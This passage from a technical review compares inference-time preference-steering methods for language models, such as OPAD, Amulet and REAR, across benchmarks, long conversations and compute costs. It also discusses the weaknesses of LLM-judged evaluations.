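Results from other groups show no consistent pattern with model size either. On Gao and colleagues' personal-preference questions, Amulet raised the reward score over plain prompting, averaged across four qualities, by about 0.09 on Llama-2-7B, 0.13 on the 13-billion-parameter version and 0.08 on the 70-billion one. In Luo and colleagues' tests of Qwen3, scored from 1 to 5, OPAD's gain was 0.19 points at 0.6 billion parameters, 0.09 at 8 billion and 0.33 at 32 billion. The gain was greatest on the largest model, though GPT-4o was the only judge for that model.

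A better model interprets the description more accurately, which improves the log-ratio, but it also follows more of the description unaided, which leaves less to amplify. Parameter counts don't show which effect is larger. The largest models in these comparisons, Llama-2-70B-Chat and Qwen3-32B, are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so any extrapolation to those models is a guess. Current models probably follow ordinary requests about tone or length well enough that little is left to amplify. Amplification seems more likely to help where a request goes against the model's training, as when Dong and colleagues asked a model to play a student who is bad at mathematics. Many current models also write out long reasoning before they answer, and developers would have to decide whether to steer that too.

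### Tests by competing groups

A method usually looks best in the paper that introduces it. Luo and colleagues ran four older methods on their own task, with the four preferences for each question combined in one prompt. These are GPT-4o's average preference scores, from 1 to 5:

| Method | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preferences | 2.58 | 3.66 | 2.78 | 3.36 |
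| Plain prompting | 2.78 | 4.19 | 3.07 | 3.97 |
| OPAD | 2.97 | 4.28 | 2.99 | 4.03 |
| Linear Alignment | 2.80 | 4.19 | 2.78 | 3.87 |
| Context Steering | 2.59 | 4.00 | 2.34 | 3.52 |
| Amulet | 2.31 | 3.79 | 2.06 | 2.92 |

Amulet and Context Steering scored below plain prompting on all four models. On three of them, Amulet also scored below the same model without the preferences. One of the three was Llama-3.1-8B, on which Amulet had scored highest in every setting in its own paper. Another judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ranked the methods on Llama-3.1-8B in the same order, so the result doesn't depend on one judge.

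Luo and colleagues blame an optimisation direction designed for a single preference. But OPAD was also designed for a single preference, and its formula moves along the same line from p_0 to p_c. It differs from Amulet in how far it moves: OPAD's published strength is at most 1, while Amulet's is 4 to 5. MATO runs Amulet's update loop at a strength of only 0.93, and the loop raised the scores. Excess strength is therefore the better explanation. Four preferences together should also shift the probabilities more than one adjective does, which would make Amulet's usual strength even more excessive. Context Steering may also have been run at too high a strength, but Luo and colleagues don't report the strength they used.

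To test REAR, Zhang and colleagues mostly used tasks with one preference or one character at a time, which is much closer to what Amulet and Linear Alignment were built for. They ran both methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using the Amulet group's code at its default settings.

| Benchmark | Greedy, plain prompting | Linear Alignment | Amulet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrefEval, explicit preference | 67.0 | 64.2 | 68.5 |
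| PrefEval, implicit, multiple choice | 71.5 | 78.0 | 70.4 |
| PrefEval, implicit, written answers | 12.0 | 12.8 | 13.1 |
| Multifaceted Bench | 75.3 | 75.6 | 75.4 |
| Ping-Pong | 2.97 | 3.01 | 2.87 |

The only large gain comes from Linear Alignment on multiple choice. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' own results, where the method also did well at picking one of four letters. On tests that require written answers, the changes are small, with some scores rising and others falling, so an unsuitable task can't fully explain the results.

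Untuned settings remain a likely cause of the poor results. Both groups were promoting their own methods and had little reason to search for the best strength for someone else's. That is a fair complaint about the comparisons, but it only partly defends the methods. Users would also start from the default settings, and a method that needs new settings for each new description loses much of the convenience of a written preference. Running the plain strength formula at s = 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 on the same descriptions would be an easy way to find out how much tuning matters.

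OPAD did best in these tests, but the preference scores don't measure how useful the answers were. GPT-4o also rated usefulness, meaning how well each answer dealt with the original request, and OPAD scored below plain prompting on all four models. On Llama-3.1-8B, usefulness fell from 4.06 to 3.58 while the average preference score rose by 0.06, a loss that outweighs the gain for almost any user.

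### Long conversations

In most of these experiments the preference sits right beside the question. In a real chat, the user may have mentioned it an hour earlier. PrefEval can imitate this by inserting extra turns between the stated preference and the question. Zhang and colleagues report these scores for explicit preferences:

| Extra turns | Approximate tokens | Greedy | Best of 16, REAR | Tree search, REAR |
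|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 67.0 | 74.1 | 77.7 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 13.3 | 29.9 | 33.4 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 8.5 | 18.3 | 20.7 |
| 20 | 4,000 | 6.7 | 14.8 | 16.6 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 4.2 | 7.0 | 8.7 |
| 100 | 16,000 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 7.2 |

Plain prompting loses most of its effect after five turns. REAR more than doubles the score at that point, its largest gain in the table. At 100 turns, REAR with tree search adds only about three points, and nearly every answer still fails to reflect the preference.

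REAR's best-of-16 can only choose among answers the model generates. If each answer had an independent 4% chance of respecting the preference, a pool of 16 would contain at least one good answer 48% of the time, and a perfect scorer would pick it. REAR's best-of-16 scored 5.6. Either the failures cluster on the same questions, leaving whole pools with no good answer, or the log-ratio has become too weak to identify the good answer. Both are plausible when the preference barely affects the next token any more.

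Accuracy falls less on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would give 25%. Greedy decoding fell from 71.5% to 46.3% after five turns and to 38.4% after 100 turns, while best-of-16 with REAR reached 41.7% after 100 turns.

Amulet and Linear Alignment have no long-context results because both ran out of memory. He et al. expect Context Steering to weaken on long inputs as well. When they moved the context to different places in a 22-sentence prompt, the output changed little, but that prompt is far shorter than 16,000 tokens.

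Copying the preference next to the new question is a simpler remedy that should be tested first. A program has to remove the preference to compute p_0, so it must already have identified the sentence that states it. With that sentence copied, plain prompting needs only one pass per token and one answer. REAR's results don't include this comparison, so they are weak evidence that steering is a good way to restore a preference the model no longer follows.

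### Time, memory and access

Luo and colleagues report training times and speeds on A100 graphics processors for both kinds of method. RiC, MOD and MORLHF are the trained methods from their comparison of trade-off curves. The figure for plain prompting comes from a separate test in the same paper.

| Method | Training (hours) | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 0 | 0.06 |
| OPAD | 0 | 0.10 |
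| Amulet | 0 | 0.15 |
| MATO | 0 | 0.16 |
| RiC | 3.4 | 0.05 |
| MOD | 131.43 | 0.12 |
| MORLHF | 143.77 | 0.05 |

The second pass accounts for most of OPAD's extra time but needs hardly any extra memory, because both passes use the same weights. In Zhu and colleagues' test, the time per token doubled while peak memory stayed at about 14 gigabytes.

Faster generation can make up for training time sooner than the training hours suggest. RiC takes 3.4 hours to train but saves 0.05 seconds per token compared with OPAD, so it makes up the training time after about 245,000 tokens, or some 800 answers of 300 tokens each. MORLHF needs around 34,500 answers. These estimates count an hour of training the same as an hour of generation and leave out data preparation. They also assume that the preferences stay the same, whereas a written description lets the user change them.

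MATO gets slower as the list of preferences grows, from 0.16 seconds per token with two preferences to 0.56 with ten. Running the passes in parallel reduces this to 0.12 to 0.15 seconds. Luo and colleagues themselves say that plain prompting may be preferable for two to four preferences when speed matters. In the same test, OPAD beat plain prompting by at most 0.14 points and took roughly twice as long per token.

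REAR's timings are another example of how much software affects speed. Linear Alignment took 6.19 seconds to generate one answer and Amulet took 18.34 seconds, while best-of-16 took 2.8 seconds to generate and rank sixteen answers. Best-of-16 ran on an inference engine built for speed, while the other two ran on research code.

Access to the model limits these methods more than running time does. Steering each token requires the probabilities of all plausible next tokens under both prompts, and control over which one is chosen. This is possible with downloaded weights but not through a service that returns only text. REAR needs only the log-probabilities of the tokens in a finished answer, with and without the preference, but the service must be able to score text that the user supplies. He et al. note that Context Steering can work through a commercial interface that returns log-probabilities.

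### Who judges the answers

Most scores in this field come from reward models or language models such as GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B-Instruct. People did the scoring in a few tests, including some of Gao and colleagues' comparisons and the system-prompt experiment by Sanchez and colleagues. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not checked their prompt-derived rewards against human judgements.

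He et al. compared GPT-4's judgments with people's on personalized film descriptions. GPT-4's ratings from 1 to 5 were unreliable because it rarely gave a 4 or a 5. When it compared two answers, it agreed with people up to 68% of the time, or 77% with ties broken. If the disagreements were random, they would make real differences look smaller. For example, if people preferred a method in 70% of comparisons, a judge that agreed with them 77% of the time would prefer it in about 61%. A systematic bias towards something that steering produces is more serious, because it can make steering look better when people would see no improvement.

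Factual errors are easy to miss when a judge scores only how well an answer fits the stated preferences. In one of Luo and colleagues' examples, the user asks what to do on a trip to Okinawa, with preferences for immersive style, the right background level, unique activities and cultural sensitivity. OPAD's answer recommended a "Kamikaze Beach" and a "Kunning Temple", both apparently invented, but scored 4 out of 5 for style, against 3 for plain prompting. The plain answer was no more reliable, since it proposed day trips from Okinawa to Hiroshima or Hokkaido. The judge was told to consider only the given criterion, and none of the four criteria covered whether the places exist.

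He et al. tested accuracy directly with OpenbookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Small strengths did not affect accuracy, and at s = 3 it dropped by at most 4.6%. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model has fewer chances to invent something when picking an option than when writing a page of travel advice.

Caricature is a subtler problem, because a judge that scores only how well an answer fits a role, as in OPAD's character test, tends to favor exaggerated answers. PrefEval handles this better by checking separately for helpfulness, consistency, hallucination and violations of the preference. Similar separate scores showed that OPAD made answers less useful on Llama-3.1-8B.

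Answer length can also distort a comparison. Zhu and colleagues told the judge of the HH-RLHF answers to ignore length, but also to reward additional background information, which the description had asked the model to supply. A longer answer could therefore still win by including more background. The main result tables for OPAD, Amulet and REAR don't give answer lengths, so readers can't check whether length affected the scores. Longer answers don't always score higher. When Luo and colleagues changed how MATO adds up its running rewards, the answers became about 7% shorter and scored higher.

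Even the human studies rarely ask people to judge answers tailored to their own preferences. In He and colleagues' study, the researchers assigned the film genres, so participants rated how well a description suited an imaginary fan of comedies, for example. A more convincing test would show people with real preferences unlabeled steered and plain answers to their own questions, and ask which they would rather keep. Someone other than the participants would have to check the answers for factual accuracy.
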